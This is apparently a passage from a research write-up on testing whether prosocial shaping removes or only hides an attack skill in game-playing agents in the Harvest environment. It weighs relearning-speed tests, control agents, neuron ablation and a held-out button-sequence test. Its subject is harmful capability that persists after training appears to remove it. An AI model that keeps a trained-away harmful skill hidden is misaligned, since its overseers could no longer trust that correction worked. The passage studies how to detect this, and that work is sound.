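The most serious dispute is over what retraining tests show. An agent that relearns to attack within a few updates may have kept the skill, or it may just learn quickly. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so the number of steps does not show whether information was hidden or removed. They add that some methods slow retraining without removing anything.

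A good control group answers much of this objection. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had the same general ability as unfiltered ones but were slow to learn the missing material, so general ability alone does not always produce fast learning. Jain and colleagues' story-writing control also learned more slowly at first, though it had caught up by 3,000 steps. Neither result shows how much general ability would help in a game. An agent that already moves and aims well might learn to attack almost immediately, even if it had never attacked before.

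The agent trained with a harmless beam, proposed earlier as a control for relearning savings, would provide the missing baseline in Harvest. This agent and the shaped agent should learn from the same supplied attacks. A separate run with reward alone would measure how long attacks take to return in practice.

Experimenters can also look for a skill without retraining the agent. They could disable small groups of neurons and measure how many accurate hits the agent makes. Jain and colleagues used this method to look for a counting skill. If attacks came back, new learning by the agent could not be the cause. But choosing which neurons to disable is a search for the old behaviour, and a long enough search might produce an attack by combining general skills. Experimenters should therefore run the same search on the harmless-beam agent to see whether it finds attacks there too.

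The method of Deeb and Roger might work for game agents if the attack contained something arbitrary to remember. For example, hitting each colour of rival could require its own random sequence of four button presses. An agent would learn the sequences for ten colours, go through prosocial shaping, and then retrain on five of them. Those five sequences would not help it guess the others. If it could also hit the remaining five colours, and an agent that had never learned any sequences could not, the shaped agent must have kept the remaining sequences. The test would detect memory for button presses, which may survive shaping better or worse than the ability to aim.
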